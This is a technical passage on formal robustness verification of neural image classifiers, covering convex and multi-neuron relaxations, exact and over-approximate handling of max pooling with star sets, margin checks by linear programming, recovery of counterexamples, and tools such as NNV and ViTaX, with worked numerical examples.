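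They also measured how large a change each method could rule out, using ten images per dataset. For digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the largest change that could be ruled out was between 1.5 and 5 times smaller than the smallest one with which the attack succeeded. Part of that gap may exist because the attack is not guaranteed to find the smallest adversarial change.

The barrier is much smaller for networks trained with such a relaxation. For one of these, with the same architecture and the same permitted change, the exact error under attack was 14.5%, and the relaxation failed to prove robustness for 17.2% of inputs. This training makes the network easy to verify, and Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier need not be a problem when one can choose the training method.

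*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit while still enclosing one neuron at a time. It relates the neuron's output to each of its inputs, not only to their weighted sum, which keeps information that the triangle discards. The resulting method is fast and proved robustness in more cases than the best triangle relaxation could.

### Enclosing several neurons together

Inequalities that involve several ReLUs at once get past the barrier more directly. In the running example, the first two unstable pixels are $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, and $\max(0,\alpha) - \max(0,-\alpha) = \alpha$. A joint enclosure can therefore include the equation $\beta_1 - \beta_2 = \alpha$ and, for the third pixel, $\beta_3 = \beta_1$. This removes the false difference between $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$ and the error it caused in the next layer.

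Finding such inequalities for all neurons takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, do it only for a few. They choose these neurons using the rules that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split next, since those rules already pick out neurons for which the separate enclosure is poor. The remaining neurons keep their individual bounds. The verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected digit networks with this method than without it. The test did not include convolutional networks.

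*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) derives the exact smallest convex set for two ReLUs that share an input $t$ between $-1$ and $1$. The range of each ReLU's argument may change with $t$. For a single ReLU, the smallest convex set then consists of all mixtures of points from two triangles, one at $t=-1$ and one at $t=1$. The description for two ReLUs builds on these triangles. The result applies only to one-layer networks.

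Joint enclosures have a limit as well. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that they remain incomplete however many neurons they combine and however much computation they use. The running example gives an idea of why. The smallest convex set around its exact output contains the images

$$\begin{pmatrix} \beta_1 & 1\\ \beta_2 & \beta_1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta_1 \ge 0, \quad \beta_2 \ge 0, \quad \beta_1 + \beta_2 \le 1,$$

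which is also what the hybrid zonotope becomes if $s$ may take any value between $-1$ and $1$. As with the L-shaped set in the second section, every convex set that contains both pieces also contains the point $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \tfrac12$, which the network never produces. The same paper shows that completeness returns if one rewrites the network in a suitable equivalent form or divides the set into polytopes. In the example, a single cut at $\alpha = 0$ is enough.

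## Max pooling: which pixel wins

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window. If the same pixel is the largest in every image of the set, the layer simply copies it, and an ImageStar handles this exactly by copying that pixel's entries in the anchor and the generators. The difficulty is that the largest pixel can change with the predicate variables. Tran and colleagues illustrate this with a window of four pixels whose values are

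$$4 + \alpha, \quad 3, \quad 2, \quad 0, \qquad -2 \le \alpha \le 2.$$

The largest value is $4+\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is above $-1$ and 3 when it is below, so no single affine map describes the output on the whole set. Average pooling avoids this problem because its weights are the same for every image.

### Finding the candidates

Call a pixel a candidate if it is the largest in its window, possibly tied, for at least one image in the set. Pixel $i$ has the value $c_i + V_i\alpha$, so it is a candidate exactly when some $\alpha$ satisfies

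$$C\alpha \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad (V_j - V_i)\,\alpha \le c_i - c_j \quad \text{for every other pixel } j \text{ in the window.}$$

A linear program can decide this. To avoid solving one for every pixel, Tran and colleagues start with the same quick range estimates as for ReLU layers. A pixel cannot be the largest if its upper bound is below another pixel's lower bound. In the example, the constant pixel 3 rules out 2 and 0. The pixel $4+\alpha$ ranges from 2 to 6, so it and the pixel 3 both remain candidates.

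Linear programs then resolve the cases that the estimates leave undecided. Suppose a window contains $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and $-0.5$, with $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$. Judging by the ranges alone, $-0.5$ could be the maximum, since each of the other two values can fall to $-1$. But $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ cannot both be at most $-0.5$, and a linear program shows this. When Tran and colleagues timed the layers of VGG19 on one input set, the five max-pooling layers and 18 ReLU layers took most of the time, because only these layers require linear programs.

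The paper's algorithm pads the anchor and generators with zeros before it forms the windows. This is harmless after a ReLU layer, where no pixel is negative. But if every pixel in a padded window is negative, a padded zero becomes the maximum. PyTorch avoids this by padding max-pooling windows with minus infinity.

### Splitting once per candidate

The exact algorithm first fills in every output pixel whose window has a single candidate. It then goes through the remaining windows one at a time, replacing each star with $q$ copies, one for each of the window's $q$ candidates. Each copy gets $q-1$ new inequalities that require its candidate to be at least as large as the others. The output pixel takes that candidate's entries from the anchor and generators. The number of predicate variables does not change.

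In the example this gives two stars, whose output pixel is

$$4+\alpha \;\text{ for } -1 \le \alpha \le 2, \qquad\qquad 3 \;\text{ for } -2 \le \alpha \le -1.$$

For windows of $p_1 \times p_2$ pixels and an output of $h \times w$ pixels in $n_c$ channels, Tran and colleagues bound the number of stars by

$$(p_1 p_2)^{\,h \cdot w \cdot n_c}.$$

The base is the number of pixels in a window, any of which might be the largest. The exponent is the number of windows, with $h \cdot w$ in each of the $n_c$ channels. The counts for each window multiply because any choice in one window can occur with any choice in another. The first max-pooling layer of VGG19 has $112 \times 112 \times 64 = 802{,}816$ windows of four pixels, so the bound is $4^{802{,}816}$, a number with more than 483,000 digits.

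As with ReLU layers, the actual number of stars is far lower when there are few predicate variables. With a single variable $\alpha$, the maximum of four linear functions can switch between them at most three times. The 802,816 windows therefore divide the range of $\alpha$ at no more than $3 \times 802{,}816$ points, so one input star produces at most 2,408,449 stars with different formulas.

In the running example, the convolution gave

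$$\begin{pmatrix} 3+\alpha_1 & 2-\alpha_1\\ -1 & 1+\alpha_1+\alpha_2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_1 \le 1, \quad -1 \le \alpha_2 \le 1.$$

The ReLU layer sets the bottom-left pixel to zero and splits the set at $\alpha_1+\alpha_2=-1$, where the bottom-right pixel changes sign. The pooling window is one pixel high and two wide. In the bottom row, the right pixel is never smaller than the zero beside it, so no split is necessary. In the top row, $3+\alpha_1$ is the larger value when $\alpha_1 \ge -\tfrac12$ and $2-\alpha_1$ when $\alpha_1 \le -\tfrac12$. Each of the two stars therefore splits again, and the exact set of pooled values $(p_1, p_2)$ has four pieces:

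| | $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge -1$ | $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1 \ge -\tfrac12$ | $(3+\alpha_1,\; 1+\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$ | $(3+\alpha_1,\; 0)$ |
| $\alpha_1 \le -\tfrac12$ | $(2-\alpha_1,\; 1+\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$ | $(2-\alpha_1,\; 0)$ |

Sometimes the ReLU splits already determine the largest pixel. In the variant with one varying pixel, the bottom row after the exact ReLU step is $(0, \alpha)$ on the star with $\alpha \ge 0$ and $(-\alpha, 0)$ on the star with $\alpha \le 0$. Each star has only one candidate for the maximum in each window, so max pooling creates no more stars.

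### One new variable per window

The over-approximate method adds a predicate variable $\beta$ for each window that has more than one candidate. In the window from Tran and colleagues, $\beta$ satisfies

$$\beta \ge 4+\alpha, \qquad \beta \ge 3, \qquad \beta \le 6,$$

where 6 is the largest value that any pixel in the window can reach. As with an unstable ReLU pixel, $\beta$ gets its own generator.

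The result is always a single star, with at most $h \cdot w \cdot n_c$ new variables. Each new variable adds $p_1p_2 + 1$ inequalities, because the published algorithm also includes a lower bound for every pixel it has already ruled out. In the example, these extra bounds are $\beta \ge 2$ and $\beta \ge 0$, which are redundant.

The upper bound is much looser than the lower ones. At $\alpha = -2$ the network always outputs 3, but the star allows anything from 3 to 6. The constant 6 also discards the relation between the maximum and $\alpha$, which matters if a later layer combines the two. If that layer computes $\beta - \alpha$, the true value lies between 4 and 5, but the star allows values up to $6 - (-2) = 8$.

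A sloping line does better. The maximum is 3 at $\alpha=-2$ and 6 at $\alpha=2$, and the chord between these two points gives

$$\beta \le 4.5 + 0.75\alpha.$$

This inequality holds because the maximum of linear functions is convex, so its graph never rises above a chord. Replacing the constant bound with the chord shrinks the region of allowed pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$ from an area of 7.5 to a triangle of area 1.5, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. The bound on $\beta-\alpha$ becomes $4.5 - 0.25\alpha$, which is at most 5, as it should be.

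In the running example, the pooled values in the over-approximate star are $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$, with

$$\begin{aligned}
&\beta_1 \ge 3+\alpha_1, \quad \beta_1 \ge 2-\alpha_1, \quad \beta_1 \le 4,\\
&\beta_2 \ge 0, \quad \beta_2 \ge 1+\alpha_1+\alpha_2, \quad \beta_2 \le \tfrac34(2+\alpha_1+\alpha_2).
\end{aligned}$$

The variable $\beta_2$ comes from the ReLU layer, and max pooling only copies it. The chord for $\beta_1$ is $\beta_1 \le 3.5 + 0.5\alpha_1$, which could replace $\beta_1 \le 4$ without extra computation.

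### Writing a maximum with ReLUs

The same chord follows from the ReLU triangle through the identity

$$\max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

With $a = 4+\alpha$ and $b = 3$, the input of the ReLU is $1+\alpha$, which ranges from $l=-1$ to $u=3$. The upper side of the triangle is

$$\frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l} = \frac{3\,(1+\alpha+1)}{4} = 1.5 + 0.75\alpha,$$

and adding $b=3$ gives $4.5 + 0.75\alpha$. The two lower sides become $\beta \ge 3$ and $\beta \ge 4+\alpha$.

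*CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to extend a fast bound-propagation method for ReLU networks to max pooling. It starts with $M=0$, which is safe after a ReLU layer, and replaces $M$ by $M + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - M)$ for each pixel $x_j$ in turn. To save time, it finds the range of $x_j - M$ by subtracting the range of $M$ from the range of $x_j$, which ignores any relation between them. For example, if $x_j = \alpha$ and $M = \alpha - 1$ with $1 \le \alpha \le 3$, the difference is always 1, but subtracting the ranges gives $-1$ to 3.

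Even so, the method did well on a small network for CIFAR-10 photographs. When each value could change by 0.0024, it proved robustness for 87.5% of the correctly classified test images, compared with 25% for DeepPoly and 26% for PRIMA, a slower method that encloses several neurons together. The results were closer on handwritten digits. For a small network with ordinary training, Bai and colleagues proved 65% of cases at 1.1 seconds per image, while PRIMA proved 79% at 230 seconds. On the largest digit network, their method proved fewer cases than DeepPoly (73% against 86%) but took less than a quarter of the time.

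Repeated comparisons can make the bound looser. Suppose that three pixels vary independently between 0 and 1. Comparing two of them gives $\max(a,b) \le \tfrac12(a+b+1)$, which allows 1.5 when both are 1. Comparing the result with the third pixel $c$, and using the fact that the maximum stays between 0 and 1, gives

$$\beta \le \tfrac14 a + \tfrac14 b + \tfrac12 c + \tfrac34.$$

The right-hand side averages 1.25 over all pixel values, so the constant bound $\beta \le 1$ is better on average here, although it was worse in the earlier window. A star can include both inequalities.

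### An exact encoding

Zhang and Xu treat max pooling as a fully connected layer that computes maxima instead of ReLUs. A maximum is piecewise linear, so a hybrid zonotope can represent it exactly. For the window from Tran and colleagues, a single two-valued weight $s$ is enough:

$$\beta \ge 4+\alpha, \quad \beta \ge 3, \quad \beta \le 4+\alpha+\frac{1-s}{2}, \quad \beta \le 3+\frac{3(1+s)}{2}, \qquad s \in \{-1,1\}.$$

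If $s=1$, these inequalities give $\beta = 4+\alpha$ and $\alpha \ge -1$. If $s=-1$, they give $\beta=3$ and $\alpha \le -1$. These two cases are the two exact stars, and additional weights turn the inequalities into the equations that a hybrid zonotope requires. If $s$ can take any value between $-1$ and $1$, adding three times the first upper bound to the second eliminates $s$ and gives $4\beta \le 18 + 3\alpha$, which is the chord bound again.

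For a whole layer, Zhang and Xu construct one output set per window and take their Cartesian product, which combines every value from one window with every value from the others. The product is exact only if the windows vary independently, contrary to what they state. For example, two windows that both compute $\max(4+\alpha, 3)$ always give equal outputs, but the product also contains the pair $(3, 6)$. An exact encoding has to use the same $\alpha$ in both windows.

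### Tighter linear bounds for larger windows

Bound-propagation methods normally keep one lower and one upper linear bound per output pixel, so the choice of bound matters more for them than for star sets. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a choice called MaxLin. Let pixel $x_i$ have the largest upper bound in the window, $u_i$, and let $l_i$ be its lower bound. Let $u_j$ be the second-largest upper bound. If $l_i \ge u_j$, then $x_i$ is always the maximum. Otherwise, MaxLin uses

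$$\beta \le u_j + \frac{u_i-u_j}{u_i-l_i}\,(x_i-l_i).$$

No other pixel exceeds $u_j$, so the maximum is at most $\max(x_i, u_j)$, and the formula is the chord of that function between $l_i$ and $u_i$. In the earlier window, $l_i=2$, $u_i=6$ and $u_j=3$, so the upper bound is $4.5+0.75\alpha$. For the lower bound, MaxLin takes the pixel whose range has the highest midpoint, here $4+\alpha$.

Ti-Lin has the same lower bound but an upper bound that can depend on two pixels. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*, state it in four cases. When more than one pixel can be the largest, their formulas amount to

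$$\beta \le t + \frac{u_i-t}{u_i-l_i}(x_i-l_i) + \frac{u_j-t}{u_j-l_j}(x_j-l_j),$$

where $t$ is the larger of the third-largest upper bound and the largest lower bound. A constant pixel contributes no term. In the earlier window $t=3$, and the result is once more the chord.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues prove that when the pixels vary independently within their ranges, no linear upper bound leaves a smaller volume between itself and the maximum than this one. MaxLin leaves the same volume, because the average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre, where both formulas give $\tfrac12(u_i+u_j)$. The two bounds differ only in slope, and which one works better depends on the layers around the pooling layer.

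If a ReLU layer comes before max pooling, an unstable pixel is zero for part of its range, so its average over evenly spread inputs is less than half its maximum. Ti-Lin gives the pixels larger weights, so its bound falls further when they are small. This helps if the verifier splits the ReLUs and treats them exactly. If the verifier instead replaces each ReLU with the upper side of its triangle relaxation, the average rises to half the maximum and Ti-Lin loses this advantage.

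MaxLin also did better in experiments. Xiao, Ma and colleagues tested it without splitting and measured the largest change per pixel for which each method could prove robustness. On a five-layer digit network, the average was 0.0129 with the older verifier CNN-Cert, 0.0182 with Ti-Lin and 0.0271 with MaxLin. MaxLin's average was 49% higher than Ti-Lin's on that network, but only 4% higher on a larger network for Tiny ImageNet photographs. Each average covers just ten images.

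Ti-Lin did better than MaxLin inside $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, a verifier that splits ReLUs. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the verifier proved 7.1% of cases with its own max-pooling bounds, 57.1% with MaxLin and 85.7% with Ti-Lin. These percentages match 1, 8 and 12 images out of 14, which is too few to measure the gain precisely. On an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, none of the three versions proved any cases. Xiao, Chen and colleagues describe MaxLin and Ti-Lin as complementary, and tested a hybrid that chooses between them according to the upper line of the preceding ReLU.

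Both upper bounds are linear in the pixel values. In an ImageStar, those values are linear in the predicate variables, so either bound could replace the constant upper bound without adding a variable or an inequality.

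## From the output set to a verdict on robustness

The network is robust if the correct class has the highest score at every point of the final set, and linear programs can check this one star at a time.

### One linear program per star and rival

Let $y$ be the correct class. In terms of the final set $R_n$, robustness means

$$\min_{s \in R_n}\,(s_y - s_j) > 0 \quad \text{for every class } j \neq y.$$

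On a star with centre $c$, generator matrix $V$ and inequalities $C\alpha \le d$, class $i$ has the score $c_i + V_i\alpha$. The margin over class $j$ is therefore linear in the predicate variables, and its minimum is

$$(c_y - c_j) + \min_{C\alpha \le d}\,(V_y - V_j)\,\alpha.$$

With $k$ stars and $K$ classes, this takes $k(K-1)$ linear programs. A VGG network has a thousand classes, so each star needs 999. If the stars are exact, the check can stop at the first minimum that is zero or negative, because that proves the network is not robust.

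The main running example has four stars after max pooling. Its scores are $s_1 = p_1$, $s_2 = p_2 + 0.75$ and $s_3 = 4 - p_1$, and the original image belongs to class 1. Substituting the pooled values of each star gives eight linear programs:

| Star | $s_1 - s_2$ | Minimum | $s_1 - s_3$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1 \ge -\tfrac12$, $\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \ge -1$ | $1.25 - \alpha_2$ | 0.25 | $2 + 2\alpha_1$ | 1 |
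| $\alpha_1 \le -\tfrac12$, $\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \ge -1$ | $0.25 - 2\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ | 0.25 | $-2\alpha_1$ | 1 |
| $\alpha_1 \ge -\tfrac12$, $\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \le -1$ | $2.25 + \alpha_1$ | 1.75 | $2 + 2\alpha_1$ | 1 |
| $\alpha_1 \le -\tfrac12$, $\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \le -1$ | $1.25 - \alpha_1$ | 1.75 | $-2\alpha_1$ | 1 |

All eight minima are positive, so the network assigns class 1 to every image in the square $1 \le u \le 3$, $0 \le v \le 2$.

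Building the set usually takes much longer than checking it. In Tran and colleagues' 2019 experiments on the aircraft networks, building took about 95% of the total time. If the set is stored as lists of corners, as in Yang and colleagues' method, the check doesn't need linear programs, because a linear function on a polytope has its minimum at a corner.

Verification tools usually look for a violation instead. *Verification Methods*, part of NNV's manual, describes an unsafe region by inequalities $Gs \le g$, and NNV tests whether the final set intersects it. For class 1 against class 2 in the running example, $G = (1, -1, 0)$ and $g = 0$, so the unsafe region is $s_1 - s_2 \le 0$, which includes ties.

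Each rival has its own unsafe region, and the final set has to avoid all of them. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the specifications in the 2026 verification competition therefore join the rivals' conditions with "or". Joining them with "and" would describe only images for which every rival scores higher than the correct class, so a tool could report "robust" for a network that misclassifies the image as a single rival.

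The check uses the scores before softmax, which turns them into the probabilities

$$\sigma_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The softmax probabilities all have the same denominator and the exponential function is increasing, so $\sigma_y > \sigma_j$ exactly when $s_y > s_j$. Leaving softmax out also keeps the final set a union of polytopes, since softmax is not piecewise affine.

A requirement on the probabilities themselves needs larger margins. For example, the correct class has a probability of at least 90% exactly when

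$$\sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(s_y - s_j)} \le \tfrac19.$$

This holds if every margin is at least $\ln(9(K-1))$, or about 2.9 for three classes, and the same linear programs can test that condition.

### What each kind of set can prove

Call a list of scores bad if some rival ties with the correct class or beats it. What follows from finding bad points in the final set, or from finding none, depends on how the set relates to the exact one:

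| Final set | Contains no bad point | Contains a bad point |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | robust | not robust |
| Over-approximation | robust | unknown |
| Subset of the exact set | unknown | not robust |

In the ImageStar paper, Tran and colleagues give an example of the difference. One of their input sets for VGG19 starts 98% of the way from a photograph of a bell pepper to an adversarial example. The over-approximate analysis returned "unknown", while the exact analysis returned "not robust" and produced an image that the network labels as a strawberry.

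An exact analysis can determine whether a network is robust only if it finishes. Tumlin and colleagues ran an exact and an over-approximate analysis on 40 tasks for the aircraft networks, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. The exact analysis ran out of time on 17 tasks, and the over-approximate analysis returned "unknown" on 15.

The variant of the running example with one varying pixel shows how the verdict depends on the method. Its centre pixel is $2 + \alpha$ with $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$, and its ReLU layer outputs

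$$p_{11} = \max(0, \alpha), \qquad p_{12} = 1, \qquad p_{21} = \max(0, -\alpha), \qquad p_{22} = \max(0, \alpha).$$

Let a fully connected layer follow directly, with scores for three classes A, B and C:

$$s_A = p_{11} + 0.3\,p_{12}, \qquad s_B = p_{22}, \qquad s_C = 2p_{11} + p_{21} - 0.9\,p_{12}.$$

The correct class is A. Since $p_{12}$ is always 1, its margins are

$$s_A - s_B = 0.3 + p_{11} - p_{22}, \qquad s_A - s_C = 1.2 - p_{11} - p_{21}.$$

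The exact set has two stars. $p_{11}$ equals $p_{22}$ on both, so the margin over B is always 0.3. The margin over C is $1.2 - \alpha$ on the star with $\alpha \ge 0$ and $1.2 + \alpha$ on the other, so its minimum is 0.2.

The over-approximate star replaces $p_{11}$, $p_{21}$ and $p_{22}$ by variables $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$, each inside its own triangle. It keeps the inequality $\beta_1 + \beta_2 \le 1$, which is enough to give the correct minimum of 0.2 for the margin over C. But it also allows $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = \tfrac12$ when $\alpha = 0$, which makes the margin over B negative. An interval method keeps only the bounds 0 and 1 for each of the three values, so it cannot prove that either margin is positive.

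| Method | Lowest margin over B | Lowest margin over C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 0.3 | 0.2 | robust |
| Over-approximate star | $-0.2$ | 0.2 | unknown |
| Intervals | $-0.7$ | $-0.8$ | unknown |

The main running example also gets the verdict "unknown" with the over-approximate star, which puts the lowest margin over class 2 at $-0.125$ instead of 0.25.

When the minimum is negative, the linear program's solution provides an image to test. The solution assigns values to the predicate variables, and the values of the input set's variables determine the image. If the network mislabels this image, the verdict changes to "not robust". Here the solution has $\alpha = 0$, which gives the original image. Its real scores for A and B are 0.3 and 0, so the network labels it correctly, but it could still mislabel other images in the input set.

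### Why separate score ranges are a weaker test

Plots of reachable sets often show a separate range for each class. In the ImageStar paper, Tran and colleagues use such a plot to show that VGG19 recognises a set of bell pepper images, since the lowest score for "bell pepper" is above the highest score for every other class. This is a valid proof. If $l_y$ is the lowest score of the correct class and $u_j$ the highest score of a rival, then

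$$s_y - s_j \ge l_y - u_j$$

for every image in the set.

Overlapping ranges, however, do not mean that the network makes a mistake. In the example with classes A, B and C, the exact ranges are

$$0.3 \le s_A \le 1.3, \qquad 0 \le s_B \le 1, \qquad -0.9 \le s_C \le 1.1.$$

A has the highest score for every image, but its range overlaps both of the others. Its lowest score and B's highest score come from different images, so comparing them doesn't show which score is higher for any single image. On each star, this weaker test requires $K$ linear programs, one for $l_y$ and one for each $u_j$, while the margins require only $K - 1$.

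Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by plotting two scores together, with the correct class on the horizontal axis and its most likely rival on the vertical. The correct class has the higher score at every point below the diagonal. For A and B, the exact set is a line segment from $(0.3, 0)$ to $(1.3, 1)$, which runs parallel to the diagonal and below it. Each plot covers one rival, so a complete proof needs a plot for every rival.

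On the 40 aircraft tasks, a method in MathWorks' AI Verification Library that bounds each output separately with intervals proved none of the properties, whereas NNV's over-approximate star method proved 19. Part of that difference comes from the MathWorks method using intervals inside the network as well as in the final comparison.

### Recovering the misclassified images

Exact stars keep the input set's predicate variables, so we can trace each bad point in the final set back to the images that produce it. Tran and colleagues proved this in 2019 for fully connected ReLU networks. It also holds for convolutional networks, because exact max pooling keeps these variables and adds inequalities on them.

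Let the input star have anchor $c_0$ and generators $V_0$, and let final star $k$ have centre $c^{(k)}$, generators $V^{(k)}$ and inequalities $C^{(k)}\alpha \le d^{(k)}$. The images for which rival $j$ ties or wins are

$$\bigcup_k \Big\{\, c_0 + V_0\alpha \;:\; C^{(k)}\alpha \le d^{(k)},\;\; \big(V^{(k)}_y - V^{(k)}_j\big)\alpha \le c^{(k)}_j - c^{(k)}_y \Big\}.$$

The union of these sets over all rival classes is the complete set of counterexamples. Each part is a star with the original anchor and generators.

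Suppose the centre pixel in the example can vary more, with $-1.5 \le \alpha \le 1.5$. The margin over B is still 0.3. The margin over C is now negative when $\alpha > 1.2$ on one star and when $\alpha < -1.2$ on the other. The network therefore chooses C when the centre pixel lies in

$$[0.5,\, 0.8) \quad\text{or}\quad (3.2,\, 3.5].$$

At exactly 0.8 and 3.2, the scores of A and C are equal.

The same calculation finds the narrow strip of failures from the first section, where the third score was $5.5 - p_1$ and all nine test images passed. With that score, the margin over class 3 is $2p_1 - 5.5$. The margin is zero or negative for $-0.5 \le \alpha_1 \le -0.25$ on the stars with $p_1 = 3 + \alpha_1$, and for $-0.75 \le \alpha_1 \le -0.5$ on the stars with $p_1 = 2 - \alpha_1$. Together these ranges give $1.25 \le u \le 1.75$, which is the whole strip, including the ties at its two ends.

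Tran and colleagues tried this on one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which scores possible instructions to a pilot. They tested the rule that the score for "clear of conflict" must never be 15.8 or more while the score for "strong right" is 15.09 or less. Of the 421 stars in the exact reachable set, 60 contained violations. Constructing the 60 corresponding stars of inputs took 0.99 seconds, and together they contain every input in the input set that breaks the rule.

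Yang and colleagues use corners to trace misclassifications back to the inputs that cause them. For each piece of the reachable set, they store the part of the input set that produces it and pair the corners of the two. When a ReLU or max-pooling layer cuts the piece, they cut the input part in the same place. Separating the incorrect part of an output piece then directly gives the corners of the misclassified input region.

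Tran and colleagues suggest using a complete set of counterexamples as a source of adversarial examples for training, and *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) uses the full region of unsafe inputs to repair a network. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues also compute the probability of a failure by assigning the inputs a truncated Gaussian distribution and calculating how much of it falls in the unsafe region. In the example, if $\alpha$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, truncated at $\pm 1.5$, the network chooses C with a probability of about 1.4%.

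An over-approximation can narrow down where the misclassified images might be, although it cannot identify them exactly. With $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$, the over-approximate star allows B to tie or win only if $\beta_3 - \beta_1 \ge 0.3$. For a given $\alpha$, the largest possible value of $\beta_3 - \beta_1$ is $\tfrac12(1 - |\alpha|)$, so only images with $|\alpha| \le 0.4$ remain in doubt. The verdict is "unknown", but the analysis has proved that all the other images are safe.

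Repeating the analysis on $-0.4 \le \alpha \le 0.4$ gives smaller triangles. The lowest margin over B rises to 0.1 and the lowest margin over C to 0.8, which proves that the remaining images are safe too, without splitting any ReLUs. The verification tool CORA uses a similar idea with zonotopes. Ladner and colleagues describe how it refines the input set by repeatedly enclosing the set of unsafe inputs.

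### Searching for the largest provable change

Besides testing whether a network is robust to a given change, one can search for the largest change that a method can prove safe, usually by bisection. The search starts with a size that the method can prove safe and a larger one that it cannot, and tests the size halfway between them. If the proof succeeds, the tested size becomes the new lower end of the interval; otherwise, it becomes the new upper end. Reducing the interval's width from 0.1 to 0.0001 takes ten tests.

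Each change up to $r$ in the centre pixel of the example gives an input set $-r \le \alpha \le r$. The lowest margins then depend on $r$ as follows:

| Method | Lowest margin over B | Lowest margin over C | Proves robustness for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | $0.3$ | $1.2 - r$ | $r < 1.2$ |
| Over-approximate star | $0.3 - \tfrac12 r$ | $1.2 - r$ | $r < 0.6$ |
| Intervals | $0.3 - r$ | $1.2 - 2r$ | $r < 0.3$ |

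Such a search gives a lower limit on the network's true robustness, unless the method is exact and every test finishes. In their 2019 paper, Tran and colleagues searched for the largest provable change to an image of the digit 1, to within 0.0001. For a network with five hidden layers and 140 neurons, they reached 0.0046 with zonotopes and with DeepPoly, and 0.0048 with the over-approximate star. The exact method proved robustness up to 0.0058 before it ran out of memory, so the true limit may be higher.

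Bisection relies on smaller input sets being easier to prove safe. This is true for the over-approximate star if it computes all pixel ranges by linear programming, because a smaller range gives a triangle inside the old one. It isn't guaranteed for DeepPoly, which may switch to a different lower line when the range changes. With DeepPoly, bisection may therefore miss the largest provable change, but the value it returns is still proved.

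The same search can also help choose test problems. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses it to pick a perturbation size for each image, between 0 and 16 levels out of 255. The search tries a smaller value if the network fails and a larger one if it is robust. The benchmark therefore avoids perturbations so small or so large that the answer is easy to find.

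### Asking several questions about one set

Each step of bisection changes the input set, so it requires a new reachable set. If only the requirement on the output changes, the same reachable set can be reused. For example, Xiang and colleagues computed a reachable set of 1,250 polyhedra and compared it with two unsafe regions. It overlapped only one of them, so the network violated one requirement and met the other.

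Similarly, the exact set in the example can be used to check more than whether A wins. With $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$, A always beats B by at least 0.25 but does not always beat C by that much. Tran and colleagues point out that Reluplex would have to start again for each such question. In the aircraft test with 60 unsafe stars, they reused the 421 stars they already had from checking another requirement on the same inputs.

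### The order in which NNV tries its methods

In practice a tool can combine fast methods with slow ones. According to Ladner and colleagues, the NNV team generally followed this order in the 2026 competition:

1. Run the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs. A failure proves "not robust", and otherwise the search continues.
2. Compute a relaxed star, which skips some of the linear programs for pixel ranges. If it contains no bad point, the network is robust.
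3. Compute a tighter over-approximation, using zonotopes to identify stable ReLUs before solving linear programs.
4. Where possible, compute the exact set.

The procedure stops as soon as one step gives an answer or time runs out. Depending on the benchmark, the reachability analysis could begin with a later step.

Sampling comes first because it takes little compute and anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The competition's organisers did this, and when two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. A "robust" verdict has no comparable check, since no single run of the network can confirm it.

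NNV also has a probabilistic method for networks that are too large for its other methods. It fits a simpler model to the network, measures the model's errors on sampled inputs and enlarges the model's output set to account for them. Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 samples for each property of an object detector. With at least 99.9% confidence, the resulting set contains the output for a new random input with a probability of at least 99.9%.

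That set may leave out the outputs of rare inputs, so it is not an over-approximation. If it contains no bad point, misclassified images are probably rare under the chosen sampling distribution, but some may exist. An attacker looks for such images, so this result is much weaker than a proof of robustness.

### Explanations aimed at one wrong label

A car that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is in more danger than one that mistakes it for a no-passing sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses reachable sets to study one such mistake at a time. Its method, ViTaX, looks for pixels that strongly affect the score of a chosen wrong class but cannot change the network's output to that class, even if they all change by up to $\varepsilon$.

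ViTaX first ranks the pixels by how fast the wrong class's score changes with each pixel. It then varies only the first $m$ pixels in the ranking, computes a reachable set with NNV and checks whether the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of the wrong one. Bisection finds the largest $m$ that passes this check, and those $m$ pixels are the explanation. The bisection requires few reachable sets, even for a large image.

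Wang and colleagues compared ViTaX with VeriX, an earlier method that handles all wrong classes together. On a network for handwritten digits, ViTaX took an average of 12 seconds and selected 121 pixels, while VeriX took 700 seconds and selected 472. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, ViTaX took 47 seconds and selected 31 input values, while VeriX took 1,536 seconds and selected 765.

A shorter ViTaX explanation is easier to read, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage, but its proof also covers less, because the explanation consists of pixels that may change safely. VeriX instead selects pixels that are sufficient to preserve the label, so the two methods' pixel counts measure different things.

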